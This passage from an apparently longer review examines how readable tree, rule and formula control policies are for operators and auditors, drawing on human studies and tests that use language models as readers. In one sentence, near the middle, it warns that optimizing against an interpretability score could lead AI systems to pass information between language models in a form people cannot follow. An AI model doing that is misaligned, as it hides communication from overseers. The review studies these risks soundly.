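10 × room + 2 × outside + 0.5 × load − 270,

has three variables, four constants and six operations, which makes 13. The operation count, here 6, is closer to the work of computing one output by hand. Some researchers use a computer's running time or the size of the program as a stand-in for that effort.

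Measuring length or operation count gives an addition and a cosine the same weight, although a cosine is much harder to work out and can make the output rise and fall repeatedly as one variable increases. Nesting adds difficulty because the reader has to know the range of the inner function before working out what the outer one does. Earlier work on formulas as policies used hand-chosen weights for each kind of symbol. Virgolin and colleagues, in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, estimated the weights from people's answers instead.

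The researchers generated 1,000 random formulas with up to four variables, using the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions with four options each, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. In four of the questions, respondents chose the closest output value for given inputs, or the right graph. The other four were about a formula's behaviour over an interval. One example was five times the square root of sin(x − 3.14) for x between −1 and 1, where the correct answer is that the function is bounded but not always defined, because the sine is negative over about half of the interval.

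The survey went to research groups and university departments, a mathematics forum on Reddit, and Twitter. In about 35 days, 334 people gave 2,672 answers. The researchers pooled all answers about formulas with the same four counts and dropped any pool with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. They scored each pool by multiplying the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The fitted formula, in percentage points, is

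score = 79.1 − 0.2L − 0.5N − 3.4F − 4.5C,

where L is the length, N the number of operations, F the number of non-arithmetic operations, and C the number of times one non-arithmetic operation directly follows another.

An operation also counts towards the length, so an addition lowers the score by 0.7 points, or 0.9 with the extra term it adds. A sine lowers it by 4.1, about as much as four or five additions with their terms. Taking the square root of that sine lowers it by another 4.1 for the root and 4.5 for the nesting. The cooling formula scores 79.1 − 2.6 − 3.0 = 73.5.

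These weights are rough. The four counts explained only about half of the variation between the pools, and the average error was 26%, far larger than the gap between most short formulas. Computing a formula's outputs and foreseeing its behaviour are separate tasks in an audit, but the score mixes the two kinds of question, so it cannot show which task a formula makes easy. The respondents came largely from mathematical and academic circles, and the formulas were random expressions in x₁ and x₂ that did not describe a real plant. The survey does support the more general point that the kind of operation can matter more than the number of symbols.

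Virgolin and colleagues then used the score to guide an automatic search for formulas. Compared with a search that minimised length, it often found longer formulas with fewer non-arithmetic operations, such as sines and logarithms. On most of the datasets, its most accurate formulas also had lower errors on new data. The researchers judged its formulas easier or about as easy to interpret, but they based this on their own inspection and did not test the formulas on a new group of readers.

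### What counting misses

Changing one leaf repaired the fault in the five-leaf cooling tree, which had cooled less just as the room became too hot. The tree has nine nodes, a depth of three and three variables both before and after the repair, so the two versions score the same on every measure in this section so far. Yet an operator would find the repaired version easier to remember and check, because the rule "never cool less as the room warms" describes much of its behaviour.

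Variable names also affect how easily operators can audit a policy, though they don't change any of the counts. If the tree tested x₁ and x₂ instead of room temperature and outside air, an operator could still trace every decision but would have no reason to suspect that any of them was wrong. Souza and colleagues present the explanation "D11 between −0.01 and 0.03", which uses only one variable but means nothing to someone who does not know what D11 measures.

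Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three things that a size measure does not separate: whether people can read and apply a model, whether it agrees with what they already know, and whether it serves their purpose. A model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling ones on even-numbered days is easy to apply but contradicts what people know about weather. One that predicts the same temperature tomorrow as today is easy to apply and fairly reasonable, but useless as an explanation of the forecast. Agreement with existing knowledge can be measured, at least in part, by having someone who knows the plant list constraints such as "output never falls as the room warms" and then counting how many the model violates.

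A small decision tree can be a poor explanation of the model it represents. In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) trained neural networks on a standard dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, labelled edible or poisonous, and distilled them into trees. One tree had an average path length of 1 because it made a single test, whether the mushroom has no odour. Another had an average path length of 6.1. They found the one-test tree nearly useless for understanding the network, while the longer tree showed which features mattered most and how they combined.

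This does not mean that operators should prefer longer trees. The one-test tree came from a network that scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the two classes, so the tree probably left out part of the task as well as part of the explanation. Schaaf and colleagues also wanted to explain a network that would keep making the decisions. If the one-test tree were the controller, a reader would know everything it does after one line, but not why smell is a good guide or when it fails.

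Fürnkranz and colleagues compare two rule lists for the same dataset, both of which identify all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms without a false alarm. One has 11 rules and 13 conditions, and most of its rules name a single feature, such as a foul odour. The other has 7 rules but 35 conditions, and its rules combine features such as a white veil, closely spaced gills and no bruising. The first list is simpler by number of conditions and the second by number of rules. The researchers find the longer rules more convincing. In their survey of 390 online workers, respondents preferred longer rules in two of four subject areas and showed no general preference for shorter ones. But the workers had no expert knowledge and were judging how plausible a rule seemed. Plausibility helps an operator accept a policy, but an auditor has to notice when a plausible rule is wrong.

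### Language models as test readers

Since counts miss so much, some researchers have instead tested how well language models can explain a policy. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses one model to explain a program in plain language, without going through it line by line. A second model rebuilds the program from the explanation alone, and a third checks the explanation for programming jargon. The score is how similarly the original and rebuilt programs behave, taking the best of five attempts.

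They first tried the method on ten small tasks in the language C, each with a readable program and an obscure one from a contest for unreadable code. All the readable programs scored 1 and all the obscure ones scored 0. Length could not have produced this result, because for one task, listing the subsets of a set, the obscure program is four lines long and the readable one is thirteen.

They then tested 20 computer-written policies for a strategy game, adding lines that did nothing:

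| Useless lines added | Share of states with the same action after rebuilding |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% |
| 10 | 86.6% |
| 23 | 73.2% |

A different policy picked at random from the same collection matched the original in 73.3% of states, so by this measure the explanation was no better than a random pick once the program had 23 useless lines. But a simple line count would have ranked the three versions in the same order, so the C programs are better evidence that the score measures more than size.

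Bashir and colleagues did not test human readers, and they warn that a language model may know more or less than the people who will use the policy. Audits pose a further problem, because a rebuilt policy can match the original in 94.5% of states and still lack the rare fault the auditor is looking for.

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the printed text of a fitted model and 200 questions about it. The questions fall into six categories, including the output for a given input, the effect of changing one variable, and the input needed to reach a given output. They cover single decisions well and the whole model to some extent, but no category tests whether the model does anything it should not. On the 157 questions held back from development, a linear formula scored 0.69, a type of tree with eight leaves 0.66, and TabPFN, a large neural network, 0.17.

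Singh and colleagues wanted models that AI agents can read, and had coding agents redesign the models to raise the score. Bashir and colleagues advise against using their own score as a target in this way, because a system could learn to pass information between the language models in a form that people cannot follow. Holding back questions guards against memorised answers, but not against text that is easier for a machine to read than for a person. The score also depends on which language model does the reading. Singh and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o, which is now old. A newer model could probably trace a tree of several thousand nodes with few mistakes, which would raise the tree's score without making it any easier for an operator to read.

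A language model may also answer without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations of how the classifiers worked. They chose test cases so that always giving the true label would score 0.5. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, and explanations added little. When the researchers replaced the class names with neutral labels, the best-scoring "explanation" merely revealed which label stood for which class.

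These experiments did not involve trees or controllers, where the same shortcut could be worse. Asked what the faulty cooling tree does as the room passes 27 °C, a language model might answer "cools more" from the general knowledge that hotter rooms need more cooling. It would then miss the fault but still answer correctly almost everywhere else. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases in which the classifier is wrong. Such cases are easy to find in labelled text, but for a controller someone would first have to find the states in which it acts wrongly.

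## Following one decision by hand

People with some technical training can follow one decision through a small tree in under half a minute, and they rarely get it wrong. But the experiments that measured this used models with at most about 20 nodes or ten rules, while distilled trees often have hundreds or thousands of nodes, so the results may not carry over. If the total size of the model slows readers down, tracing a decision in a large tree could be hopeless. A large tree may not be much worse than a small one if the delay comes from the number of steps to the answer, because its paths are only a few times longer.

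### Tracing small trees

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked people 98 questions about small decision trees. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and insects, mostly by yes-or-no properties such as having feathers or laying eggs. Each tree had 3 to 11 leaves and at most 20 nodes, and the longest path had seven tests. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered every question and 17 answered only the 30 classification questions. All 69 were researchers, staff or students in computing, and 20 had a doctorate in data mining.

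| Task | Mean time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal from a list of its properties | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Work out which properties would have to change, or stay the same, to put an animal in another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find the property that sets the unusual members of a class apart | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

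Classifying an animal is essentially the same task as tracing one decision of a controller. The data-mining experts answered 99% of these questions correctly, with a median time of 13 seconds. The students took about two seconds longer and made three times as many errors, though still only a few in a hundred. Experience mattered much more for finding an unusual property, where the experts scored 89% and the students 64%. That task requires comparing leaves, as does finding many faults.

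Operators might do somewhat worse than this on a real controller. The animals were familiar, so a respondent who saw that an animal had feathers could answer "bird" without reading the tree. A controller's tests also tend to compare a reading with a threshold such as 26.4 °C, which is slower and easier to get wrong than checking a yes-or-no property. Piltaver and colleagues want the survey repeated in fields with more numbers, such as medicine. Their respondents had also practised first, and after each group of questions they saw how they compared with everyone else, which made the survey competitive.

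### Path length and tree size

Piltaver and colleagues varied the size of the tree separately from the depth of the leaf that held the answer. In 18 comparisons, the same people answered classification questions that differed only in the number of tests on the path. Respondents took significantly more time on the longer path in 13 comparisons and rated it harder in 16, but their accuracy didn't change.

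Extra leaves also slowed people down, but less than extra depth did, and only when the question was not trivial. If the first test gives the answer, it makes no difference whether the rest of the tree has two leaves or ten. Tree size may matter on longer paths because the reader has more chances to lose their place among neighbouring branches. The effects of size and depth differed less when respondents had to check a statement or find an unusual property, since both tasks involve reading more than one path.

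Respondents also rated how comprehensible 11 of the trees were as a whole. Their average ratings correlated much more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with the depth of the tree (0.57). How complicated a tree looks to an operator is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to trace one decision.

The way a tree was presented also affected how comprehensible people found it. Respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible than the other. They rated a diagram 2.3 points above plain text, a tree with 4 leaves 1.9 points above one with 10, and meaningful names 1.5 points above meaningless ones. Thus, replacing a diagram with text made a tree seem harder to understand by a wider margin than going from 4 leaves to 10 did. These ratings are opinions, and Piltaver and colleagues did not time people on the different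 layouts.

Putting a negation in a statement slowed checking and increased errors more than adding leaves or lengthening the path did. This could be a problem for long rule lists, where justifying the fiftieth rule involves 49 negations.

### Tables, trees and written rules

The same policy can also take the form of a decision table. Each row gives one combination of conditions, and in a "single-hit" table every state matches exactly one row. The five-leaf cooling policy from the first section becomes:

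| Room above 27 °C? | Load above 40 kW? | Outside air above 20 °C? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | either | yes | 100% |
| yes | either | no | 30% |
| no | yes | yes | 70% |
| no | yes | no | 40% |
| no | no | either | 20% |

With the room at 26 °C, the load at 60 kW and the outside air at 25 °C, the reader looks for the row "no, yes, yes" and finds 70%. Each condition has its own column, whereas a tree can repeat a test in several branches and the conditions in a rule can appear in any order.

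*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees, ordinary rules and rules with oblique tests. Working on a credit-scoring problem with two possible answers, business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured accuracy, time and confidence, and the tables did best. Piltaver and colleagues cite this experiment as agreeing with their own finding that smaller models are easier to understand.

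Other experiments have favoured trees over tables. In *Structured tools and conditional logic*, an older laboratory experiment on aids for programmers, trees worked better than structured English (rules written in restricted prose) when participants had to identify the conditions that lead to each action. Structured English worked better than tables. In *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness*, a Slovenian study of decision-support software, users rated trees clearer and easier than tables of rules, three-dimensional graphs or lists of weights.

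The results may disagree because the tasks differed. Looking up a case in a finished table is easy, but finding every condition that leads to a given action means collecting rows from all over the table. Tracing one decision means looking up a case, so Huysmans and colleagues' result is probably more relevant here. It may not hold for large policies, though. A table needs a column for every variable the policy uses, even if each decision depends on only three of them. The 100-leaf power-grid tree would take 100 rows, most of them filled with "either".

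### Searching a rule set

To trace a decision in a rule set, the reader first has to find the rule that applies. In a tree, each answer determines which test to read next, so the reader doesn't have to search. The total number of rules could therefore matter more in a rule set than the total number of leaves in a tree.

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested this with rule sets about the tastes of imaginary aliens. Under one rule, an alien might want vegetables and grains when it is calm, or when it is nodding and the weather is sunny. Participants saw the rules, a description of the situation and a proposed meal, and had to decide whether the meal suited the alien. A medical version used the same logic, with symptoms in place of situations and drugs in place of foods. Since nobody knows what aliens like, participants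 could not rely on general knowledge the way the language models tested by Poché and colleagues apparently did.

The researchers ran three experiments in each version, varying the length of the rule set, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often conditions recurred. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed data from the 452 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. The rule sets in the length experiments had 2, 6 or 10 lines.

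Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, repeated the six experiments with a slightly different design and 900 new recruits, of whom they analysed 367. The two papers share most of their authors. Lage and colleagues also asked participants to predict outputs and to judge the effect of changing one observation. The longer technical report on these later experiments is titled *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, which Narayanan and colleagues had already used as a subtitle. There are therefore two sets of data, with 1,500 recruits in total.

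The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, among people who answered correctly:

| Change to the rule set | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicine | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in each rule's output | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out inside the rules instead of defining them separately | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
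| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Extra lines slowed people significantly in both versions in 2018. In 2019, they did so in only one of the two after correction for the number of tests. New concepts slowed people significantly every time. Repeated conditions had little effect, even though some methods for learning rule sets are designed to avoid overlap between rules.

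Accuracy changed little as the rule sets became more complex. In the 2018 medical version it fell slightly with longer rule sets and rose slightly with more concepts, and in 2019 none of the changes to the rules affected it significantly. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people seem to have handled harder rule sets by taking longer. People under time pressure can't do that. In pilot studies for the later experiments, participants with a time limit made far more mistakes because they preferred guessing to running out of time.

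### Steps that a reader cannot skip

A newly defined concept is a name for a combination of conditions. In the cooling policy, an engineer could define "strained" to mean that the load is above 40 kW and the outside air is above 20 °C, then write a rule that runs the unit at 70% when the plant is strained and the room is at 27 °C or below. People were between 8 and 15 seconds faster when the conditions were written out in the rules instead, although the researchers had expected separate definitions to help by making the rules shorter.

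Part of the reason is that a definition adds a line, and the reader has to go back and forth between it and the rule. Participants also had to work through every concept to reach the answer, whereas they could skim most of the extra lines in a longer rule set and ignore the ones that did not apply. A concept is therefore more like an extra test on a path, and an irrelevant rule is more like an extra leaf elsewhere in a tree. On this reading, the alien rule sets and the animal trees give much the same result: a step the reader has to take adds more time than material the reader can skip.

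This does not mean operators should avoid named concepts. The experiments used arbitrary names, such as "windy" for an alien that is coughing or checking the news, and each question was about a different alien, so participants could not get used to the names. An operator who has used the term "free cooling" for years does not need to look it up. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiar or frequently used concepts still slow people down.

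The task made at least as much difference as the rules. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed observation would affect the verdict than to predict an output, and they made more mistakes, probably because they worked out the recommendation twice, once for each set of observations. Participants in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* found "what if" questions quicker than tracing, but their questions were different. An operator therefore cannot count on a "what if" question being quick.

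Even short rule sets were too much for many recruits. Lage and colleagues excluded 59% of their participants, nearly all for failing the practice questions, compared with 25% in the 2018 experiments. Some of them were no doubt rushing to get paid, but Lage and colleagues think the tasks were also hard for laypeople. The remaining participants had shown they could do the task, so in that respect they are a reasonable stand-in for trained operators but a poor guide to how untrained people would do.

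### Four questions about a Ms. Pac-Man tree

None of those models controlled anything. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) tested a tree distilled from a neural network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Fifty participants had to work out which action the tree would take in four game states, then rate their trust in it from 1 to 5. The full tree earned almost exactly the same game score as the network, so the experiment could in principle have shown whether people can follow a tree that performs well.

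The published details are inconsistent. Qian and colleagues evaluated the full tree in the game but printed a version pruned to a depth of three, which can have at most eight leaves. In their worked example, the path through the printed tree compares feature 13 with 0.81, feature 7 with 1.97 and feature 11 with 20.08. They write that they based the four questions on this tree, yet the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, and omit feature 13, which the printed tree tests first. The questions may belong to a different version of the tree.

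Qian and colleagues chart the participants' answers and response times but don't state an overall accuracy or an average time. They tested only one tree, so the results could not show the effect of size even if the materials matched. At most, the results are evidence of how well 50 people answered four questions about some small tree. They don't support the idea that anyone can follow the full tree whose score the paper reports.

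The trust ratings are even harder to interpret. The tree's 16 inputs are numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers have no explicit meaning. As with a cooling tree that tests x₁ and x₂, someone could trace all four decisions perfectly and still have no good reason to trust or distrust the tree.

### From 20 nodes to thousands

The trees that control simulated infrastructure are far larger than anything in these experiments, but the gap is much wider for leaves than for paths:

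| Model | Leaves or rules | Tests on the longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Alien rule sets, largest | 10 | not applicable |
| Animal trees, largest values | 11 | 7 |
| Power-grid tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds | 100 | 18 |
| Three liquid-cooling trees in *LC-Opt* | 830 to 1,993 | 17 to 28 |

The distilled trees have roughly 9 to 180 times as many leaves as the largest animal tree, but their longest paths are only about 2.5 to 4 times as long. Path length seems to matter more for tracing than the number of leaves, so the animal-tree experiments are a better guide to large trees than the small size of the animal trees suggests.

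A rough calculation gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose that the average classification question about animals took three tests. At 17.8 seconds per question, each test took about 6 seconds, so a path of 18 tests would take just under two minutes and one of 28 tests just under three. Both fit into the five minutes between control steps on the simulated grid. If readers slip independently at each test, the chance of tracing 18 tests correctly is

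0.976^(18/3) = 0.976⁶ ≈ 0.86,

and for 28 tests it is about 0.80. But accuracy in the animal survey did not fall as paths got longer, which suggests that many of the errors were slips of other kinds, such as clicking on the wrong answer. The true figure for an 18-test path could therefore be anywhere from about 86% to 98%, and only an experiment with deeper trees could narrow that down.

The same tree written as an unordered rule set would be much harder to use. At 1.0 to 3.8 extra seconds per rule, searching 100 rules would take between two and six minutes. The larger building controller of An and colleagues has 1,646 leaves. Searching that many rules would take between half an hour and an hour and three-quarters, but the controller acts every 15 minutes. These figures extrapolate the measurements far beyond ten rules, and a practised reader would surely find shortcuts. Even so, operators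 who are expected to trace decisions by hand should have a tree rather than a long list of rules.

There are other reasons to be unsure how well operators would do. The people in these experiments were mostly computing researchers, students and online workers, and none of the experiments set out to recruit people who run plants. Operators know what the variables mean, which should help them notice a misread value. But they may also have to trace a decision while an alarm is sounding, and the pilot studies with time limits suggest that time pressure would make them less accurate.

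A control-room display can show only the path or rule that produced the current action, so the operator doesn't have to search a diagram with thousands of nodes. Piltaver and colleagues kept their trees small partly to keep the text legible, but legibility no longer limits tree size when the screen shows one path at a time. The operator then has to check up to 18 or 28 comparisons against the current readings, however many other leaves the tree has.

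## Understanding a whole policy

An operator who sees one path at a time can check the current decision, but cannot tell from that path what the controller will do if the load doubles overnight. To predict that, the operator has to understand the whole policy well enough to anticipate its actions and describe its general behaviour without tracing each case. For example, someone who understands the repaired cooling tree knows that it never cools less as the room warms, and can apply that to states they have never looked up.

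Short paths make individual decisions easy to trace, but tracing is a slow way to learn a whole policy. An operator who traced 50 ordinary decisions in the power-grid tree would reach its dominant leaf about 45 times and see at most half a dozen leaves. Even visiting every leaf may not be enough. In the staircase tree for the pump, no single path shows the simple rule behind the tree.

Operators who cannot foresee what a controller will do may step in too late. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, retells what happened at Hoogovens, a Dutch steel-rolling mill where productivity dropped abruptly in 1975 after the company installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand how the control programs worked and stood back until something was clearly going wrong. Because they intervened late, the mill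 did worse than plants with traditional controls. The study recommended displays that help operators predict performance and understand the system's decisions, not just see the current state.

### Correct trees that chess experts could not follow

Chess endgames were an early test of whether people could understand a machine-made tree, because a computer can list every position in a small endgame and work out the correct result of each. In the late 1970s J. R. Quinlan wrote ID3, an early relative of the greedy algorithms that now fit distilled trees, and used it on endgames such as king and rook against king and knight. ID3 fitted a tree to a sample of positions, added some of the positions the tree got wrong, and repeated this until no errors remained. A tree with no errors on any position is certain to be correct. But chess experts struggled to understand such trees because they were so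 complex, according to Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*.

Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, proposed that programs should stay within a "human window", meaning that a person can both memorise them and execute them mentally. Programs for the chess endgame of king and pawn against king can fail either requirement. The endgame has 83,622 legal positions with Black to move. A table of all the results is trivial to use, but nobody could memorise it. A program that searches ahead needs little more than the rules of chess, but nobody could run it mentally, since checking whether the pawn can safely run to the last row can mean examining 30,000 positions. A large decision tree, like the table, is easy to execute but very hard to memorise.

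Even a fairly small policy can fall outside the window. In 1977 Don Beal wrote a table of 48 rules that separated the wins from the draws in this endgame. The rules were correct and very fast, but Shapiro describes them as completely opaque to human inspection.

### Nine small trees instead of one

Shapiro, who worked with Michie, wanted rules that were "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand them and check them mentally against any given position. In Shapiro's method, structured induction, an expert first splits the problem into named subproblems. For each of the simplest ones, the expert chooses the yes-or-no questions that seem relevant, a programmer writes a short piece of code to answer each question, and the expert supplies example positions with their correct results. ID3 fits a small tree to the examples. The expert then looks for positions that the tree gets wrong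 and adds them to the examples. The finished tree serves as a single yes-or-no question in the tree above it.

Timothy Niblett was the expert for king and pawn against king. Shapiro then took on a harder endgame, in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion (becoming a queen) and Black has a king and a rook. It has 209,718 positions with White to move, and no chess book that Shapiro consulted covered it. The top-level tree decides whether White can win:

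```
Can White safely capture the rook?
├─ yes: won
└─ no:  Can Black exploit a delay to the promotion?
        ├─ yes: not won
        └─ no:  Does Black control the promotion square?
                ├─ yes: not won
                └─ no:  Is White in stalemate?
                        ├─ yes: not won
                        └─ no:  Does Black threaten a delayed skewer?
                                ├─ yes: not won
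                                └─ no:  won
```

A skewer is an attack that forces the king to step aside and exposes the piece behind it. The questions about delays and skewers are answered using trees of their own. The whole solution has nine trees on four levels, none with more than seven questions, and it classifies every position correctly.

The nine trees have 108 nodes in total, slightly more than the average of 95.6 for 50 single trees that Shapiro had ID3 build from the same basic questions. But the structured version gives a reader less to take in at once. Its top-level tree has 11 nodes and gives a rough but accurate description of the endgame to someone who has not read the other eight.

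Much of this clarity came from the expert. The structured solution needed 61 example positions. Single trees that ID3 built from the same examples classified only 72% of positions correctly on average, compared with 62% for always answering "won". A neural network has no named subproblems, so dividing a distilled tree this way requires either a person who knows the plant or a method that finds useful parts automatically.

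Structure also made errors easier to fix. The first version took four weeks and was wrong in 1,918 positions. Six more weeks of work with a chess master reduced that number to 15. Shapiro found those 15 only when a complete table of results became available, but then corrected them in under two hours because the program could print the named questions that led to each answer.

The node count understates the size of this solution, however, because it leaves out the code that answers the basic questions, which averaged about 15 statements per question. For the simpler endgame, Shapiro and Niblett often altered a question to fix a single wrong position, and the questions became cumbersome and hard to understand even though the trees stayed small. A tree can also classify a position correctly but give the wrong reason. The experts had supplied a question about checkmate, but ID3 left it out of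 the top-level tree because other questions happened to give the right answer in those positions. A reader would have concluded that White had failed to win because of a delay, when White had already lost.

Shapiro rated the trees from different methods "poor", "good" or "excellent" for brain-compatibility, apparently by personal judgement, and did not test them on readers. Shapiro makes a good case in the thesis that structure helps, but does not measure how much.

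### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues turned the idea of a window into something that an experiment can test. One group of people studies examples of a task, while another studies the same examples together with an explanation taken from machine-learned rules. Both groups then face new cases without help. The explanatory effect is

effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

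An explanation is beneficial if its effect is positive and harmful if its effect is negative. This test comes much closer to measuring whole-policy understanding than a tracing test does, because people have to apply what they remember to cases they have not seen.

The "cognitive window" consists of two conjectures about when an explanation can help. One concerns learning the rules. Ai and colleagues picture a learner as searching through all the sets of rules that could be true, and suggest that an explanation does harm if this space is larger than

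B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n),

where m is the number of templates a rule can follow, p is the number of basic concepts, j is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n is the number of rules that everyone in the group can take in. In their experiment m was 4 and p and j were both 2, so each additional rule multiplied the space by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules give a space of 1,024, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. With the templates and concepts fixed, the bound amounts to a limit on the number of rules.

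The other conjecture concerns the effort of applying the rules, measured by the number of symbols a person has to process. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself, and finding a legal move on it takes 34. If applying the learned rules takes at least as much effort as solving the problem with only the most basic knowledge of the game, the explanation should bring no benefit.

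The first three trials used ordinary noughts and crosses and showed no consistent effect. Most adults already played well, and the schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed by the information. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the "Island Game", which has exactly the same structure but which few people would recognise. Players take territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

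Ai and colleagues asked 90 online workers to choose moves in 15 game positions, of which five could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. The workers then practised on nine more positions and saw the right answers, and one of the two groups also saw explanations in words and pictures. Finally, both groups answered rotated and reflected versions of the first 15 positions. The analysis covered the 58 workers with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group.

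| Position | The learned rule, in short | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Winnable in one move | Make the move that wins | None found |
| Winnable in two | Make two threats at once and leave the opponent with none | Beneficial (p = 0.028) |
| Winnable in three | Make one threat, so that the opponent's reply leaves a position winnable in two | Harmful (p = 0.005) |

This pattern fits the window. The one-move rule saves no effort, since anyone who knows the game would look for a winning move anyway. The three-move rule expands into seven smaller rules, and Ai and colleagues suggest that people learned only some of it. People who remember only part of a complicated rule may do worse than people who rely on their own judgement.

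The support for the exact bound is weaker. The researchers estimated n from participants' written descriptions of their strategies, in the same experiment that the bound is supposed to explain. Online workers seldom described more than two rules, and a small group of students seldom described more than four. The evidence for the harmful effect is also limited to one type of position in one game. Still, it is a reason not to assume that giving operators a large tree as training material can do no harm.

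The written answers also suggest that predicting and describing are separate abilities. Nobody described the three-move strategy well, yet participants had chosen correctly in roughly half to three-quarters of the three-move positions they wrote about. An operator might likewise learn to predict what a controller will do without being able to explain it to a colleague, but an auditor who has to write down what the policy does needs both abilities.

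### Questions about structure

A year before VIPER, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tested whether people could answer questions about a model's overall structure while looking at the model. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a 31-node tree and a shorter rule list, both copied from a model that predicts diabetes. One question was which group of patients a stop-smoking programme should target. To answer it, a reader has to find where in the model smoking changes the prediction, and following a single patient's path is not enough.

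The students were more accurate with the tree (p = 0.02), even though it was much larger. The clearest difference was on a question about patients who take arthritis medication. With the rule list, 65% realised that only its first three lines mattered for these patients, while 91% answered the corresponding question about the tree correctly. Unlike an ordered list, a tree keeps everything about one group of patients under one branch. Bastani and colleagues note that Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, who proposed a kind of rule set called "decision sets", had found the same difficulty with ordered lists in 2016.

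The students also compared a decision set with a 15-node tree for balancing a pole on a cart. Two of the three questions concerned symmetries that a good controller should have, such as choosing the same action wherever the cart is on its track. Confirming this requires checking the whole policy for tests of the cart's position. Students did at least as well with the tree as with the decision set, but the difference was not statistically significant. The policy did depend on position, probably because the simulation always started the cart in about the same place, so the policy might fail if the cart started somewhere else.

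These results show that people with technical training can answer structural questions about trees of 15 to 31 nodes, and that layout can matter more than size at this scale. They provide little evidence about trees with hundreds of leaves. The students could also skip any question they could not answer within a minute or two, and they knew more about models than most operators do.

An operator's understanding of one tree may also not carry over to its replacement. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them in pairs. With 20,000 samples for each test, only 67% of corresponding nodes matched on average, compared with 25% for an older method. If engineers retrain a controller and distil it again, the new tree may behave much like the old one but look quite different, and operators would have to learn it afresh.

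### Working from memory

The students in that study could look at the model while they answered. Operators often have to predict what a controller will do without consulting its tree, for instance when they plan maintenance or notice that a pump sounds wrong. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers*, measured how much worse people do when they can't see the model.

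The study's 16 participants, nearly all graduate students, worked with film ratings grouped by period and by the viewers' age, sex and occupation. Some saw patterns taken from the leaves of a decision tree of depth seven, which could include inequalities and negations. Others saw simpler patterns, produced by the researchers' method, that fix some values and leave the rest open, such as "1980 to 1984, male, any age, any occupation". Participants judged whether other groups of viewers had given top ratings, first with the patterns in view and then from memory. A second task compared sets of five and ten of the simpler patterns.

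| Patterns | Correct with patterns in view | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| First task: ten from a decision tree | 79% | 63% |
| First task: ten simple ones | 85% | 79% |
| Second task: five simple ones | 77% | 77% |
| Second task: ten simple ones | 83% | 67% |

The second task is more relevant to tree size because both sets of patterns have the same form. More patterns helped people while they could see them but hurt once they could not. A larger tree may likewise be a better reference document but leave operators with a worse mental model of the controller.

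Each percentage comes from eight people answering six questions, so the fall from 79% to 63% is a difference of only eight answers out of 48. Wen and colleagues also designed the method that performed best. But the patterns came from only ten leaves, and if people struggle to remember ten, they are unlikely to remember the 1,646 leaves of the larger building controller.

### Rules that sound right

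People do not always prefer what they understand best. In the second task, nine of the 16 participants preferred the ten patterns to the five, although the ten were harder to use from memory. A survey by Fürnkranz and colleagues found a weak preference for longer rules in some subject areas. They argue that a longer explanation can be more convincing than a shorter one when all else is equal. They define plausibility as how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation for a prediction. They connect the preference for length with known biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two things to be more probable than one of them alone.

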